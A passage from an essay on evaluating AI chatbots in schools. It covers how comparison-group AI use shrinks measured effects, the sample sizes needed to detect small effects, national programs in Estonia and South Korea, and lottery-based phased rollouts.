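A harder problem is that students in the comparison group use AI too. Suppose that using an open chatbot for homework lowers unassisted scores by 0.2 SD. In a trial, everyone in the group given a chatbot uses it for homework, but 60% of the comparison group also use one, roughly the share of American high schoolers who did so in late 2025. The difference between the groups is then 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08 SD. Detecting that difference takes about 2,450 students per group, compared with 390 if no one in the comparison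 group used AI.

For a school deciding whether to provide a chatbot, 0.08 SD is a fair estimate of what its decision would change, but the 0.2 SD figure is the relevant one for what AI is doing to students' reasoning. As more students use chatbots on their own, trials will tend to find smaller effects even if the effect on each student stays the same. Supporters of the small-effects view could mistake this for confirmation.

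### Learning from national programs

Some governments have started national programs without waiting for trials. Estonia's AI Leap set out in 2025 to give about 20,000 upper secondary students access to AI tools and to train their teachers. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March 2025 and let schools decide whether to use them. That August, after one term, its National Assembly reclassified them as supplementary material. A trial can't forecast a decision like that, and the decision matters more to what students learn than whether the software's effect is 0.05 or 0.15 SD.

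National programs could also provide evidence that small trials can't. To detect an effect of 0.06 SD, the average in the 141 trials, researchers need about 4,400 students in each group if they randomize students individually. In a rollout, whole schools are assigned together, so researchers need more students. If 100 students take the test in each school, and differences between schools account for 3% of the variation in scores after adjusting for earlier scores, each group needs about 17,000 students, or 170 schools. Estonia's program is too small for that, though it is large enough to detect an effect twice as large. South Korea has thousands of schools, which would be enough to detect the smaller effect.

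A ministry could run such a test without denying anyone the technology by drawing lots to decide which schools get an AI tutor this year and which get it next year. This is fairer than giving it first to the schools that lobby hardest. Before the draw, supporters of each view would write down the range of scores they expect in maths, on unfamiliar problems solved without AI, and on telling right AI answers from wrong ones. A single year would still be too short to catch slow changes like those in Peru's schools after they went online, so the ministry would need to make the second group wait longer or keep testing both groups after everyone has the tutor.
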